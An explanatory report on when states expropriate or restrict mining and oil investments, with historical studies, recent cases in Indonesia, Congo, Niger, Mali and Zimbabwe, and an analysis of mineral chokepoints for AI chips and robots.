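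Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, avoids most of that repetition by dating nationalization to the founding of a national oil company. Across 65 producing countries from 1945 to 2005, he still finds a link between nationalization and high prices. He also finds that governments were more likely to nationalize after others had done so, probably because retaliation became less of a threat. Mexico faced an oil embargo after nationalizing in 1938, as did Iran after 1951. An embargo would have been much harder to sustain in the 1970s, when it would have had to cover most of the world's exporters at once. In the seizure condition, L (the lost investment and sanctions that a seizure brings) falls as more countries nationalize.

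Governments also copied one another. When Brazil set up its national oil agency in the late 1930s, its energy commission cited the state companies of Bolivia and Argentina as examples to follow. If each decision depends partly on earlier ones, the 1970s wave looks more like one very large event than dozens of independent tests of the price theory. Because price and imitation peaked together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the wave.

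Mahdavi's most interesting exception is Iran, which nationalized its oil in 1951, when prices were low. From 1930 to 1950, Britain consistently received more of the profit from Iranian oil than Iran did. Saudi Arabia split its oil profits nearly equally with the United States and didn't begin nationalizing until 1974. This fits the idea that people judge a contract by whether it seems fair, although a comparison of two countries can't establish much, and Saudi Arabia did eventually nationalize.

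In the 2000s, expropriation became harder to distinguish from ordinary regulation. In December 2006, Shell sold control of the Sakhalin-2 field to Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, after a Russian environmental agency threatened to withdraw its licence. In August 2007, Kazakhstan cited environmental violations when it suspended the Italian company Eni's work on the Kashagan field. Guriev and colleagues link both cases to high oil prices. But either project may also have broken environmental rules, so anyone compiling a list of expropriations has to guess the government's motive.

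### Price or production: Bolivia and Venezuela

Bolivia's three expropriations give mixed support to the view of Jaakkola and colleagues that rising production matters more than price.

Standard Oil arrived in Bolivia in 1921 and paid a royalty of 11%. Around the time of the Chaco War with Paraguay (1932–1935), the company began shutting down equipment and moving it abroad, which many Bolivians saw as a betrayal. The government took its assets in 1937. Wartime anger seems to explain the seizure better than high oil prices or a production boom. Prices weren't high at the time, and production probably wasn't booming while the company was moving equipment out of the country.

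Gulf Oil's case fits the production argument well. Its output grew so fast in the 1960s that revenues rose even as oil prices fell. Production dropped sharply right after the military government expropriated the company in 1969.

The third episode involved both causes. Bolivia cut taxes and privatized its state oil company in the 1990s, and BP, Petrobras, Repsol, Total and others invested heavily in gas. Production was already rising quickly when the public began to grow angry at the companies' profits in the early 2000s, before energy prices surged. The surge then allowed President Evo Morales to go much further. Taxes on some fields reached 82% in 2006, and his government then nationalized certain foreign assets.

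A list of nationalizations can miss states that rewrite the terms without seizing anything, as Venezuela did for years before it took over its oil industry. A law of 1943 split oil profits roughly evenly between the companies and the state, and production more than tripled between 1944 and 1958. The government then raised its share from 51% to 65% in 1959, to about 71% by 1969 and to as much as 90% by 1972. The oil price drifted down from $16 a barrel in 1943 to $14 in 1972. Venezuela nationalized the industry outright only after the price shock of 1973, and it paid the large foreign companies about 20% of the market value of their assets.

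A study that counts only nationalizations would record one event for Venezuela in the 1970s, during a price boom. But the state had already taken most of the profit by then, through tax rises in years when the price was flat or falling. Under Duncan's definition, those tax rises would also be expropriations if they broke the companies' original terms.

The two explanations overlap because, in the seizure condition, a government is tempted by V, the surplus still to come from a project, which grows with both output and price. International comparisons pick up the effect of price easily because every producer faces the same one. A gas discovery in Bolivia raises V only in Bolivia, and neither Duncan nor Guriev and colleagues were looking mainly for such local effects. So a company that watches only the commodity price will probably miss some of the danger, especially if its own mine has just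 turned out to be much better than expected.

### Are democracies safer for investors?

Duncan finds that democracies were more likely to expropriate. In his model, a country that had been independent for some time had a 6% chance of expropriating in a boom year of the 1960s or 1970s if it scored lowest on a standard index of democracy, and a 50% chance if it scored highest. He suggests that political groups in a democracy know they may soon lose power, so they care less about investment that would arrive after they had gone.

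Guriev and colleagues, using the same database of political institutions, find the opposite for oil. Governments were more likely to nationalize where democracy was weak and where the head of government faced few constraints. They argue that checks and balances hold a government to the country's long-term interest. Mahdavi's results also suggest that non-democracies were more likely to nationalize oil. According to UC Santa Barbara, his later book describes nationalization as a gamble by leaders, especially dictators, who need money quickly to shore up support.

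Duncan's results give no support to the idea that the studies disagree because democracies tend to raise taxes while dictators tend to seize property. That could explain the disagreement, since Duncan counts tax rises and the oil studies count mainly changes of ownership. But Duncan reports much the same results when he analyses seizures, forced share sales and taxes separately. This is a weak test, with only 12 to 20 cases of each kind.

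The comparison behind each result probably matters more. Duncan's finding on democracy comes from comparing countries with one another, so anything else the more democratic mineral exporters had in common could explain it. Jamaica, for example, was a parliamentary democracy that was part of the bauxite wave, and a few countries like it could strongly affect a sample with 50 events. When he keeps only countries that were independent before the Second World War, the effect of democracy is still positive but statistically much weaker. Guriev and colleagues also compare each country with itself over time, and they still find that a country was more likely to nationalize when its institutions were weaker. This is better evidence that weak institutions themselves raise the risk.

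This evidence is about oil, however, and several of the largest oil exporters are monarchies that nationalized together in the 1970s. The Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* asked for more care about when the conclusions of Mahdavi's book would apply to other minerals. Copper and bauxite exporters had a different mix of governments, and nobody has repeated the oil studies' within-country comparison for the minerals Duncan studied.

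In data from Asiedu and Lien (2011), more democratic countries received more foreign investment relative to the size of their economies, but only among the 65 countries where oil and minerals made up less than half of exports. The 22 countries that depended on resource exports showed no visible relationship. Resource companies may see little protection in democracy, or they may go wherever the ore is. A moderate effect could also go unnoticed among only 22 countries, so these investment patterns don't settle whether democracy protects resource companies.

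The evidence is even less consistent when autocracies are divided into types. Wilson and Wright report that legislatures are associated with a lower risk of oil nationalization in military and one-party regimes, but a higher risk in regimes built around a single ruler or royal family. In the raw figures, legislatures are associated with lower risk in both groups. Regimes built around a ruler or family nationalized oil in 4.1% of years without a legislature and 1.6% of years with one. The higher risk appears only after adjusting for country, year and other factors, and the whole comparison rests on 29 nationalizations. *Reconsidering the Rubber Stamp Thesis* (2022), which uses detailed case comparisons instead of regressions, finds that legislatures in autocracies restrain oil nationalization less than recent research had suggested.

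The safest assumption for a mining company is that it has little protection during a boom, whether or not the country holds elections. Australia and Canada had strong courts and stable democracies, but their governments still took more from mining companies when prices were high.

### Why companies go back

Conoco returned to Venezuela in the 1990s. A member of its treasury department explained, "When the door opened, we took the opportunity." In 2007, the company lost its assets there for a second time. BP, Chevron, Statoil and Total stayed and let the state oil company raise its share from 40% to 78%, while ConocoPhillips and ExxonMobil left.

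Hajzler shows that this willingness to invest in risky places is widespread. In 42 developing countries from 1993 to 2006, resources made up 35% of the foreign investment in countries that had recently expropriated, against 16% in those that had not. The expropriating countries weren't noticeably more dependent on resources, so geology doesn't explain the gap. Hajzler attributes it to the cheap mineral rights that risky governments offer. In the 1990s, for instance, Venezuela cut the royalty on many oil contracts to 1%. Most such contracts are confidential, so his explanation is hard to check more widely.

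The 35% is a share of foreign investment, not an amount. *The Politics of FDI Expropriation*, which covers 1984 to 2014, finds that countries with high investment risk typically receive little foreign investment overall. The resource share may therefore be high partly because makers of cars and clothing, who can choose among more locations, stayed away.

The figure for safer countries is also low because some of them keep foreigners out of resources in the first place. Mexico banned foreign ownership by decree. Hajzler lists Thailand and Malaysia as countries with limited foreign investment in resources and no record of nationalizing them, but the list Wilson and Wright use has Malaysia nationalizing oil companies in 1973. Researchers evidently disagree about which countries belong in which group.

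The state also has reasons to want the companies back. Çakır Melek finds that oil output per worker, relative to the United States, was lower in the five years after nationalization than in the five years before, by about 30% in Algeria, a third in Venezuela, half in Peru and 60% in Colombia. This was partly because the industries hired many more people without producing much more oil, and partly because they lost expertise. The foreign share of managers and engineers in Algeria's oil industry fell from 98% in 1962 to 28% in 1971. In the seizure condition, such losses lower e, the fraction of the surplus that the state can keep if it runs the project itself. A government that overestimates e will seize assets it would have done better to tax.

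Zambia nationalized its copper mines in 1969, and foreign investment collapsed and stayed low until the late 1980s. After 1991 a new government privatized the mines, and investment and production recovered. In 2007 the government raised taxes again.

### Expropriations that never happened

Expropriation returned after 2000, but often in less visible forms. After a calm period in the 1980s, some scholars had predicted that it would disappear, as Johnston, Janz and Mahdavi (2015) recount in *How Taking from Foreigners Affects Domestic Human Rights*. They cite a World Bank survey in which 9% of executives at multinational companies said they had experienced expropriation in the previous three years, while 37% had experienced a breach of contract. Some of those breaches would be expropriations under Duncan's definition but would never appear in a list of nationalizations. Guriev and colleagues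 chose to study oil partly because seizing an oil company is conspicuous. A change in how a mine must value its exports for tax can move as much money, but few people outside the company would notice.

Counts of seizures leave out other losses. In Venezuela, oil exploration began to decline in 1957, around the time the government adopted a policy of granting no more concessions and almost two decades before nationalization. Companies pumped more from their existing fields and looked for fewer new ones. Using a model of the industry, Çakır Melek estimates that nationalization, including the long anticipation of it, reduced the industry's profits by 65% between 1961 and 1980, a period that fell mostly before the nationalization itself.

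In *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*, a brief for the FREE Network of economics institutes, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022) find similar caution across many countries. They study all the major oil companies' assets that started producing between 1974 and 1999. Investment, production and tax payments all occurred about two years later in countries with weak institutions than in countries with strong ones, as Thomas and Worrall's model predicts for companies that rely on a self-enforcing agreement. Toews and Troya-Martinez also use data from 1960 onwards, which include a period when expropriation was much harder, to argue that the risk of expropriation causes the delay.

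Some projects are never built, like the $1,000 million mine in the worked example. Its host state would appear in Duncan's data as having no expropriations, just like a country that always honored its agreements. The recorded rates, such as 10.1% in a boom, therefore come from places where a company thought the risk worth taking, and they probably understate the danger in places that companies avoided.

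## What have mineral-rich states demanded since 2020, and did it work?

Since 2020, governments that want more from their minerals have mostly restricted exports, required local processing or demanded shares in new projects. The law firm Gibson Dunn notes in *Resource Nationalism's New Frontier* (2026) that companies bringing expropriation claims now rarely allege outright seizure. They usually object to an export ban, a revoked licence or a quota that has stripped their project of its value. Seizures still happen, as they did in Niger and Mali in 2025.

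The newer measures avoid one of the main drawbacks of nationalization. A state that seizes a mine has to run it and may keep only part of the surplus (a low e in the seizure condition). A ban on raw exports leaves the company, its engineers and its capital in place, and changes only what the company may do with the ore.

| | What the state wanted | Instrument | Company response | Result by late 2026 |
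|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, nickel | Smelters at home | Ban on ore exports | Built smelters | Over 60% of world output (2024) |
| Congo, cobalt | A higher price | Export bans and quotas | Divided over the quotas | Price rose, then fell; second ban |
| Niger, uranium | Control of the mine | Nationalization | Arbitration, exploration elsewhere | Uranium stock still blocked |
| Mali, gold | More revenue | New mining code, seizure of gold | Stopped mining, then settled | Mine at about half its 2024 output |
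| Zimbabwe, lithium | Processing at home | Bans on exporting ore, then concentrate | Committed money to plants | Too early to judge |

### Indonesia's nickel ore ban

Indonesia has about 44% of the world's nickel reserves, according to SOAS's *Indonesia’s Nickel Boom* (2026), but for years it mainly exported raw ore, and the higher-value processing happened elsewhere. A 2009 mining law required companies to process ore in the country. According to CEPI (2026), the government banned ore exports in January 2014 to enforce the law, relaxed the ban in 2017 and fully restored it in January 2020. That was two years earlier than planned, so companies that had counted on the original date lost two years of ore sales.

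Foreign investors then paid for many new smelters in Indonesia. *Should countries follow Indonesia to add value to critical minerals*, an article from the British development institute IDS, reports more than 40 smelters and says Indonesia's share of world nickel production rose from 6% in 2015 to over 60% in 2024. Starting from 2015 somewhat overstates the policy's effect, because the first export ban was in force that year and had probably reduced mining, but the increase would be large from any starting year. Indonesia's share of the world's battery-grade nickel production also rose from almost zero to 30%.

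The smelters have probably given the Indonesian government more bargaining power over the companies that own them. A company that once had only a mine to lose may now have a smelter to lose as well, and a smelter built for Indonesian ore is worth much less without that ore. Gibson Dunn reports that the government kept adding processing requirements through 2025. The ban was still in force in mid-2026, and Vietnam, Chile and Congo increasingly cite it as they design their own rules.

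### Congo's cobalt quotas

Congo mainly wanted a higher price for its cobalt. It mined about three-quarters of the world's supply before it began restricting exports, so it could raise the price by selling less. It banned all cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas eight months later. According to Gibson Dunn, the limit is 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027, less than half of recent world production, with a tenth of future volumes reserved for "strategic national projects".

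Congo's cobalt exports fell further than the quotas required. According to MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026), Congo shipped 61,441 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, down from more than 145,000 in the same months of 2024. Three-quarters of the annual quota would have been about 72,000 tonnes. The price of cobalt hydroxide, Congo's main cobalt export, more than quadrupled to a peak in April, then almost halved.

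The result depends heavily on that price. In a rough calculation, exporters selling 42% of their earlier volume would earn about 70% more than before if the price quadrupled, but about 15% less if it only doubled. They can still sell the withheld cobalt later, but they have to store it until then, and buyers who know about the stocks may be in no hurry to pay more.

The Swiss mining company Glencore endorsed the quotas, while China's CMOC opposed them. Both had earlier declared force majeure, which excuses a company from delivering under a contract when events outside its control prevent it. CMOC had expanded its output quickly before the first ban, so a limit on volume probably cost it more than it cost Glencore. According to Ncube (2026), in *Congo's Cobalt Quotas Push Miners Toward Copper*, companies also shifted their attention to copper, which the quotas do not limit. Much of Congo's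 cobalt comes from mines that produce both metals.

In June 2026 the government began taking value from the companies more directly. The regulator said it would cancel any export rights that companies had not used in the first half of the year and reassign them to a state-controlled entity (Reuters, *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas*, 2026). The companies can only lose from this rule, and it looks more like the expropriations Duncan counted than the quotas did.

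Congo banned cobalt exports again on 30 November 2026, until further notice. The ban covers cobalt from all mining, industrial or by hand, according to ABC News' *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for batteries* (2026). The regulator blamed slower consumption, rising inventories and speculation, and promised a review after four months. MiningMX reports that traders had worried about recycled cobalt, and that a new ban could benefit Indonesia, the second-largest producer. High prices encourage recycling and mining elsewhere, so each new restriction may affect the price less than the last.

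So far this has not driven every investor away. In December 2025 Congo signed a partnership that lets American investors bid first on certain mineral projects.

### Niger's takeover of Orano's uranium mine

The French state-owned company Orano held 63.4% of Somaïr, which mined uranium at Arlit in northern Niger, and Niger's state held the rest. The military officers who took power in July 2023 kept the border with Benin closed, which cut the mine off from its usual port, according to *À qui profitera l'uranium du Niger ?* (2026), an article by the French campaign group Survie. Orano could not export, so it stopped production at the end of October 2024. In December it announced that it had lost control of its mines in the country, and in June 2025 Niger nationalized Somaïr.

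Niger's government accused Orano of taking more than its share of the uranium, which the shareholders had agreed to divide in proportion to their stakes, as Reuters reported in *Niger to nationalise Somair uranium venture operated by France's Orano* (2025). *Uranium du Niger* (Hessoun, 2026) cites government figures that put Orano's share of the revenue between 1971 and 2024 at 86% and Niger's at 9.2%. If those figures are right, Orano may have broken the contract first, and Niger was not just demanding better terms than it had signed. But seizing all of Somair goes well beyond restoring Niger's 36.6% share.

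Niger has gained very little money from the seizure so far. By the end of May 2026 it had not exported any uranium since the nationalization, and more than 1,800 tonnes, worth about $380 million, remained in the country. Hessoun gives two main reasons. An international tribunal ordered Niger in September 2025 not to sell or transfer the uranium, which frightened buyers. Niger also has no coast, and its relations with Benin and Togo were too poor for it to rely on their ports. In the seizure condition, e therefore depends on whether the state can deliver the uranium to a buyer, as well as on whether local workers can run the mine.

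Niger's government moved about 1,000 tonnes of uranium from the mine to the capital, Niamey, despite the tribunal's order, and was offering it for sale in October 2026, according to Amoussou (2026) in *Uranium*. That month the mining minister met two companies linked to Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear group. The government had given the Arlit permit to a new state company in August, World Nuclear News reported in *Niger awards Arlit uranium mining permit to state-owned company* (2026). Orano, which once got 15% of its uranium from Niger, has looked elsewhere and now holds 18 prospecting permits in Botswana, according to Traoré (2026) in an article also titled *Uranium*.

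A dispute over another uranium project in Niger, Madaouela, ended in a deal. The Canadian company GoviEx had spent about $160 million exploring and planning a mine there when the government withdrew its rights in 2024. In September 2026 GoviEx's successor, Atomic Eagle, signed a new agreement that gives the state 40% of the project, as World Nuclear News reported in *Agreement clears way for resumption of Niger uranium project* (2026). The company will pay $5 million at first and drop its arbitration case in return for a renewable ten-year term and a promise of stable tax and legal rules.

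The government may have treated the two companies differently partly because Madaouela still has no mine. It needed an investor to pay for one, whereas at Arlit it could hope to keep operating what Orano had left. Atomic Eagle's bargaining position will weaken once it has built the mine. The state has promised it stable rules, but according to the company's predecessor, the state broke a 2007 agreement.

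Other investors have come forward too. In September 2026 the US government approved up to $414 million in loans for a third uranium project, Dasa, according to Reuters' *US seals big uranium investment in Niger, two years after troops left* (2026). As Conoco's return to Venezuela suggested, a seizure doesn't keep every investor away for long when the deposit is good enough.

### Mali's dispute with Barrick

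In 2023, Mali adopted a mining code designed to raise more revenue from mines that were already running. Barrick, a Canadian company, owned 80% of the Loulo-Gounkoto gold complex, and the state owned the rest. In January 2025, during a dispute over how much Barrick owed, the government seized three tonnes of gold, according to *Emerging markets exerting more control over strategic minerals*, an analysis by the risk consultancy Verisk Maplecroft. The complex stopped producing the same month.

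Barrick and Mali settled in November 2025. Barrick reportedly paid $430 million and had to write off $1.0 billion in revenue (The Deep Dive, *Niger Signals Orano Thaw With Somair Uranium Handback*). The company regained control of the complex in December, and Mali later moved to extend its licence by ten years. A year after the settlement, Barrick's new international chief met Mali's prime minister and pledged to respect the 2023 code (Mann, 2026, *Barrick Chief Meets Mali Prime Minister*).

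Of the two West African governments, Mali's has clearly done better. It got money, and the company accepted its new law. But the standoff was expensive. Ecofin Agency's *Barrick's Mali Gold Complex Rebounds After Shutdown* (2026) puts production at about 190,000 ounces in the first half of 2026, compared with 723,000 in all of 2024, so the complex was running at a little over half its 2024 rate. The state bears part of that loss through its 20% stake and its taxes.

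The settlement resembles the bargain in the worked example, where a higher state share left both sides better off than seizure, but the example did not include a shutdown like the ten-month one in Mali. Barrick had already sunk its money in the mine, but it could still hurt the government by leaving the mine idle, and neither side knew how long the other would hold out. The licence extension may help the deal last, because it gives Barrick more future profit to protect.

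### Lithium in Zimbabwe and Chile

Zimbabwe banned exports of unprocessed lithium in December 2022. Companies could still export concentrate, which is crushed ore with much of the waste rock removed. The government then required them to process all concentrate locally by February 2026. This pushed two Chinese companies, Huayou Cobalt and Sinomine, to commit hundreds of millions of dollars to processing plants, according to *The new mercantilism of resource nationalism*, an article from the free-market institute ECAEF.

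The government has therefore made two demands. A company that had built a concentrator to meet the first then needed a second plant, and it had more to lose by refusing. *Resource nationalism*, an opinion article in the Zimbabwean newspaper NewsDay, calls the 2026 step abrupt and the timetable unrealistic compared with Indonesia's, which took about ten years. Zimbabwe is Africa's largest lithium producer, but it has less market power than Indonesia because buyers can turn to Australia or Chile. It is too soon to say whether the policy has succeeded, because announced spending may not lead to working plants.

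Chile produces about 24% of the world's lithium. In April 2023 President Gabriel Boric announced that the state would take a majority stake in every lithium project. His successor, José Antonio Kast, took office in March 2026 and sounds friendlier to business. But Gibson Dunn notes that Chilean law still does not allow ordinary mining concessions for lithium, so a company needs a contract with the state. This is resource nationalism, but it creates little holdup for a new project unless the state changes its terms after the company has built its plant.

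### Have high prices brought expropriation back?

Copper cost about $6,175 a tonne in 2020 and about $13,070 in the first half of 2026, a rise of well over half after inflation. By Duncan's standard, copper has probably been in a boom, and if the old pattern held, we would expect more expropriation.

Verisk Maplecroft's Resource Nationalism Index, which scores government control over mining and energy, seems to fit that prediction. It placed 38 developing countries in its two highest risk categories in early 2025, up from 29 in 2020 and 22 in 2016. The share of copper production in countries in those two categories rose from 17% in 2016 to over 33%. Over five years, Chile moved 34 places toward the high-risk end of the ranking, and Peru moved 15.

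The timing is less convincing. The number of countries in the top categories grew by seven in the four years before 2020 and by nine in the five years after, which is nearly the same rate. If the recent rise in prices were the main cause, we would expect faster growth after 2020. Much of copper's rise also came after the early-2025 data, so the index can't yet show how governments have responded to it. The index also measures state control in general, so a country can score badly because it has always kept companies out, without breaking any contract.

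It also missed two of the cases described here. Mali was in the medium-risk category when it seized Barrick's gold. Congo's score had been improving when the country imposed its first cobalt ban in the same quarter.

The individual cases only partly fit the price theory. Gold was near a record high when Mali seized Barrick's stock, uranium was well above its 2020 price when Niger took over Somaïr, and lithium was close to its peak when Zimbabwe first banned ore exports. But Mali and Niger both had military governments that had taken power in coups, and Niger's quarrel with France was about much more than uranium. Indonesia was enforcing a 2009 law, and Congo restricted exports because cobalt was cheap.

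Congo's case suggests that the link between high prices and resource nationalism doesn't hold for every policy. Governments are most tempted to seize mines in a boom, but one that controls most of the world's supply may restrict exports in a slump to raise prices and create profits it can share in. Duncan's finding that expropriation was rarer when prices were very low would therefore have been a poor guide for a cobalt buyer in 2025.

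### Can an export ban build an industry?

The main argument for these policies is that they help a country develop, because a country that sells raw ore earns much less from it than the countries that turn it into metal, batteries and machines. In *Critical Minerals & Resource Nationalism 2.0*, Riofrancos and Lebdioui (2025) argue that nations should strive for sovereign control over their resources, but that relying on minerals for development carries considerable risks. In their view, long-term success requires the ability to foresee technological change, strong environmental rules, inclusive government and a broader industrial policy that the minerals fit into.

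They also ask, "For whom are the minerals critical, and for how long?" For example, one common type of battery, lithium iron phosphate, contains neither nickel nor cobalt. A country that spends a decade building a nickel or cobalt industry could find that carmakers and robot makers have switched to batteries that don't need its metal.

Some evidence supports the hope that poor countries can move into processing. Akimitsu compared reserves, mining and refining for minerals used in AI, and found that for every mineral with reported reserves, the reserves are the least concentrated of the three and refining is the most. Geology doesn't determine where refineries are built, so in principle a government can attract them. But the finding is discouraging for a government that has ore and little else, because ore alone evidently hasn't been enough to attract refineries.

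*Mining Nationalism and Export Restrictions* (2026), a study from the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), compares attempts to build local processing for chromium in Zimbabwe, copper in Zambia, nickel in Indonesia, lead in Mexico and phosphates in Morocco. It concludes that success depends less on which measure a government chooses than on whether the country has affordable energy, enough water, suitable transport and an industry that will buy the processed material. A CEPI paper encourages African governments to coordinate their export controls, but warns that bans will not work without a good business environment and good governance.

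Five cases are too few to separate the effect of a ban from the conditions around it. A country with cheap power and good ports might have attracted smelters without one. But Indonesia had nickel for decades before its ban, and the large expansion in smelting came afterwards. It seems most likely that a ban can speed up investment that was already close to profitable, but can't make up for an unreliable electricity supply.

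Even a successful export ban may benefit the country less than the production figures suggest. OECD's *Trade and domestic effects of export restrictions* finds that in Congo, Argentina, Zimbabwe and Indonesia, the added value generally came from the first steps of processing or went largely to foreign investors.

Suppose a tonne of ore sells for $50 abroad, and a ban forces the mine to sell it to a local smelter for $30. The ban moves $20 from the mine to the smelter. If foreigners own the mine and local people own the smelter, the country gains at the foreigners' expense. If the ownership is reversed, the country loses $20 a tonne, which the smelter's wages and taxes have to make up for. A government may still think the ban worthwhile if local workers learn skills that help them start other industries, but those gains come more slowly than new smelters and are harder to measure.

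### Lost investment

Critics worry most about mines that companies will never build, and Mali offers some of the clearest evidence. *Mali's Golden Rebound* (2026) reports that industrial gold production rose by about 30% in the first half of 2026, to 23.5 tonnes, after falling to 42.2 tonnes in 2025. Despite this increase, the mines ministry's own plan forecasts output below 60 tonnes a year through 2029, according to Reuters' *Mali's gold output seen staying below 60 tons through 2029* (2026), which says the decline began with the new mining code and the disputes. A ministry has little reason to make its own policy look bad, so this forecast deserves more weight than a mining company's complaint would.

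Investment in Mali hasn't stopped, however. In August 2026 another Canadian company, B2Gold, won a permit to expand around its Fekola mine, as Lazenby (2026) reports in *B2Gold wins Mali permit after guidance cut*. A company can often expand an existing mine for less than it would cost to start one elsewhere, so it may keep investing on terms that would deter a newcomer. Exploration by companies without mines in Mali would be a better test of whether the country's terms deter investment.

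South Africa may show what happens over a longer period. It put mineral rights under state custody in 2002 and introduced strict rules on black ownership in 2004. A commentary in Caixin Global blames these changes for a collapse in exploration budgets and for the country's place among the five least attractive in a 2025 survey of mining investment. South Africa also had years of power cuts and rail problems, so the ownership rules can't explain all of it. Lost investment should appear first in exploration, because a mine can take well over a decade to find and build. If a country deterred exploration in 2025, its output might not fall until the late 2030s.

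## Which inputs to AI chips and robots could a state withhold?

A step in a supply chain is a chokepoint when one state or firm controls it and users cannot quickly replace it. To hold up buyers, a state needs a large share of supply. Congo mines so much cobalt that it could push up the price, while Zimbabwe has much less power over lithium buyers. Even a large share may not be enough, because buyers may be able to use a substitute or wait.

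### A test for exposure

How badly a state could hurt the buyers of an input depends mainly on five things:

- how much of the world's supply comes from that state
- whether buyers can switch to something else or use less
- how long their stocks would last
- how long it would take to build new supply elsewhere
- the input's cost share, which is the fraction of a product's cost that goes on that one input

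How much a stockpile helps depends on how long it takes to find or build a replacement. If a chip plant keeps six weeks' supply of a gas and loses a supplier that provides 30% of it, the plant uses its stock at 30% of the normal rate, so the stock lasts 20 weeks. If the plant loses its whole supply, the stock lasts six weeks. The plant might find another seller in that time, but Akimitsu estimates that building a mine takes four to five years, even where the deposit is already known.

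### Measuring concentration

Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use when they review mergers. To calculate it, square each supplier's share of the market, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a market with a single supplier scores 10,000, and one with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce it. American authorities treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. They normally count companies, but for minerals Akimitsu counts countries. Counting countries suits the study of holdup because a government can stop the exports of every company on its territory at once.

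Gallium's concentration score is 9,804, close to the maximum, because China produces about 99% of it. The score rose from 9,401 in 2020 as producers elsewhere stopped. For four other minerals, Akimitsu gives separate scores for the ore in the ground, the mines and the refineries.

| | Reserves | Mining | Refining or processing | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 | 93% |
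| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 | 90% |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 | 79% |
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 | 48% |

Copper mining is about as concentrated as a market with eight equal producers, while graphite processing is close to having a single producer. The refining scores for graphite, rare earths and cobalt are the square of China's share, so they leave out every other refining country. This makes little difference, since even if one country did all the cobalt refining outside China, the score would rise only from 6,241 to 6,682.

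A more serious weakness is that the index measures only who supplies an input today, while a buyer also needs to know how soon someone else could supply it. Akimitsu accepts that a large share may give a supplier little power where new producers can enter easily.

### Why refining is more concentrated than mining

China has only 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but does most of the refining. Brazil has about a quarter of the reserves of both graphite and rare earths and produces almost none of either. Geology therefore can't explain why so many refineries are in China.

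Akimitsu blames several market failures. A new refinery needs a secure supply of ore and committed buyers, and an established rival can cut its prices until the newcomer fails. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared, and Western silicon smelters closed when electricity prices rose. Each closure made sense for the company, but together they left most of the market to one country. Refiners also improve with practice, and Chinese companies have two decades of experience. Finally, a company that buys from the cheapest refiner has no reason to consider how its purchases help increase a foreign government's power.

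This explanation is convincing for gallium, where producers in three countries left the market for the same reason. For rare earths, looser environmental rules in China probably also helped, because separating the metals creates a lot of toxic waste. Either way, other countries could build refineries again, but investors would have to spend the money first and trust that prices would stay high enough to recover it.

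### Why a cutoff matters more than a price rise

Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and contains $10 worth of some metal, or 0.1% of the cost. If the metal's price rises tenfold, the chip costs $10,090, an increase of 0.9% that the manufacturer would hardly notice. But if the metal is unavailable, the manufacturer can't make the chip.

If each unit of a product uses a fixed amount of an input, the percentage rise in the product's cost is the percentage rise in the input's price times the input's share of the cost. Akimitsu concludes that the main danger from the minerals in AI hardware is losing access to them, because their cost shares are so small. Electricity is a partial exception because it is the largest operating cost of running an AI model, although the hardware costs more over the life of a data centre.

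A state that can credibly threaten a cutoff could charge far more than the market price, or ask for something other than money. The buyer's next best option limits how much the state can demand. A chipmaker might spend $1 million a year on a metal and stand to lose $400 million in profit without it. If it could recover the same amount from scrap for $5 million, no state could charge it more than that for the metal. With no alternative, it would in principle pay up to $400 million.

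How much the state can charge also depends on how quickly an alternative source could be built. If a new refinery could open in three years, a very high price would last three years at most, and the prospect of paying it would help get the refinery built. A state that wants steady income should therefore keep its price below what an alternative would cost, though one seeking a political concession may accept losing the market later.

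A state that cuts off a minor metal also gives up little revenue. The world produced about 909 tonnes of gallium in 2025, which even at $1,000 a kilogram would be worth less than $1 billion. By contrast, Chile mines about 23% of the world's copper, and a year without copper sales would cost it roughly $69 billion at the average price in early 2026.

### Gallium and other chip materials

Gallium is used in some chips and in the converters that manage a data centre's power, a use that the IEA mentions, according to Axios' *AI development's other challenge besides power*. Akimitsu lists no real substitute for gallium and no recycling beyond manufacturing scrap. This slightly overstates the danger to computing, because the main AI processors are made of silicon and older silicon converters can replace some gallium ones, though less efficiently. But a data centre designed around gallium converters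 would need new parts, and redesign takes time.

China's dominance of gallium may be among the easier ones to break, even though gallium has the highest concentration score of any mineral Akimitsu measured. New supply should be easier to build than for most metals, because gallium is a by-product of alumina and an existing alumina plant needs only an extra recovery unit. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing alumina and zinc processing could yield five times as much gallium as the world now produces. Since China began requiring export licenses for gallium in 2023, companies have announced recovery projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States.

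Tungsten is less concentrated, with a score of 6,242, and probably harder to replace. China mines 79% of it, and the available substitutes only reduce how much tungsten a product needs. Akimitsu names tungsten and rare-earth processing as the two cases where users could not quickly engineer around an interruption.

Silicon metal is the raw material for chip wafers, and China makes 87% of it. It is smelted from quartz, which is abundant, so any region with cheap electricity could make more. Wafer makers also need a far purer quartz for the crucibles in which they melt silicon, and most of that comes from mines around Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped those mines in September 2024, and they reopened within weeks. A United States export ban could last much longer, and its most likely targets would be wafer makers in China.

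Tin and tantalum look less vulnerable to holdup. Tin is used in the solder that attaches chips to circuit boards, and China, Indonesia, Myanmar and Peru all mine a lot of it. Congo and Rwanda together mine more than half of the world's tantalum, which is used in small capacitors and, in tiny amounts, in the wiring inside advanced chips. Manufacturers can often use ceramic capacitors instead, but replacing the tantalum inside a chip would be harder. Much of the mining in Congo and Rwanda is small-scale, so their governments may also struggle to control exports.

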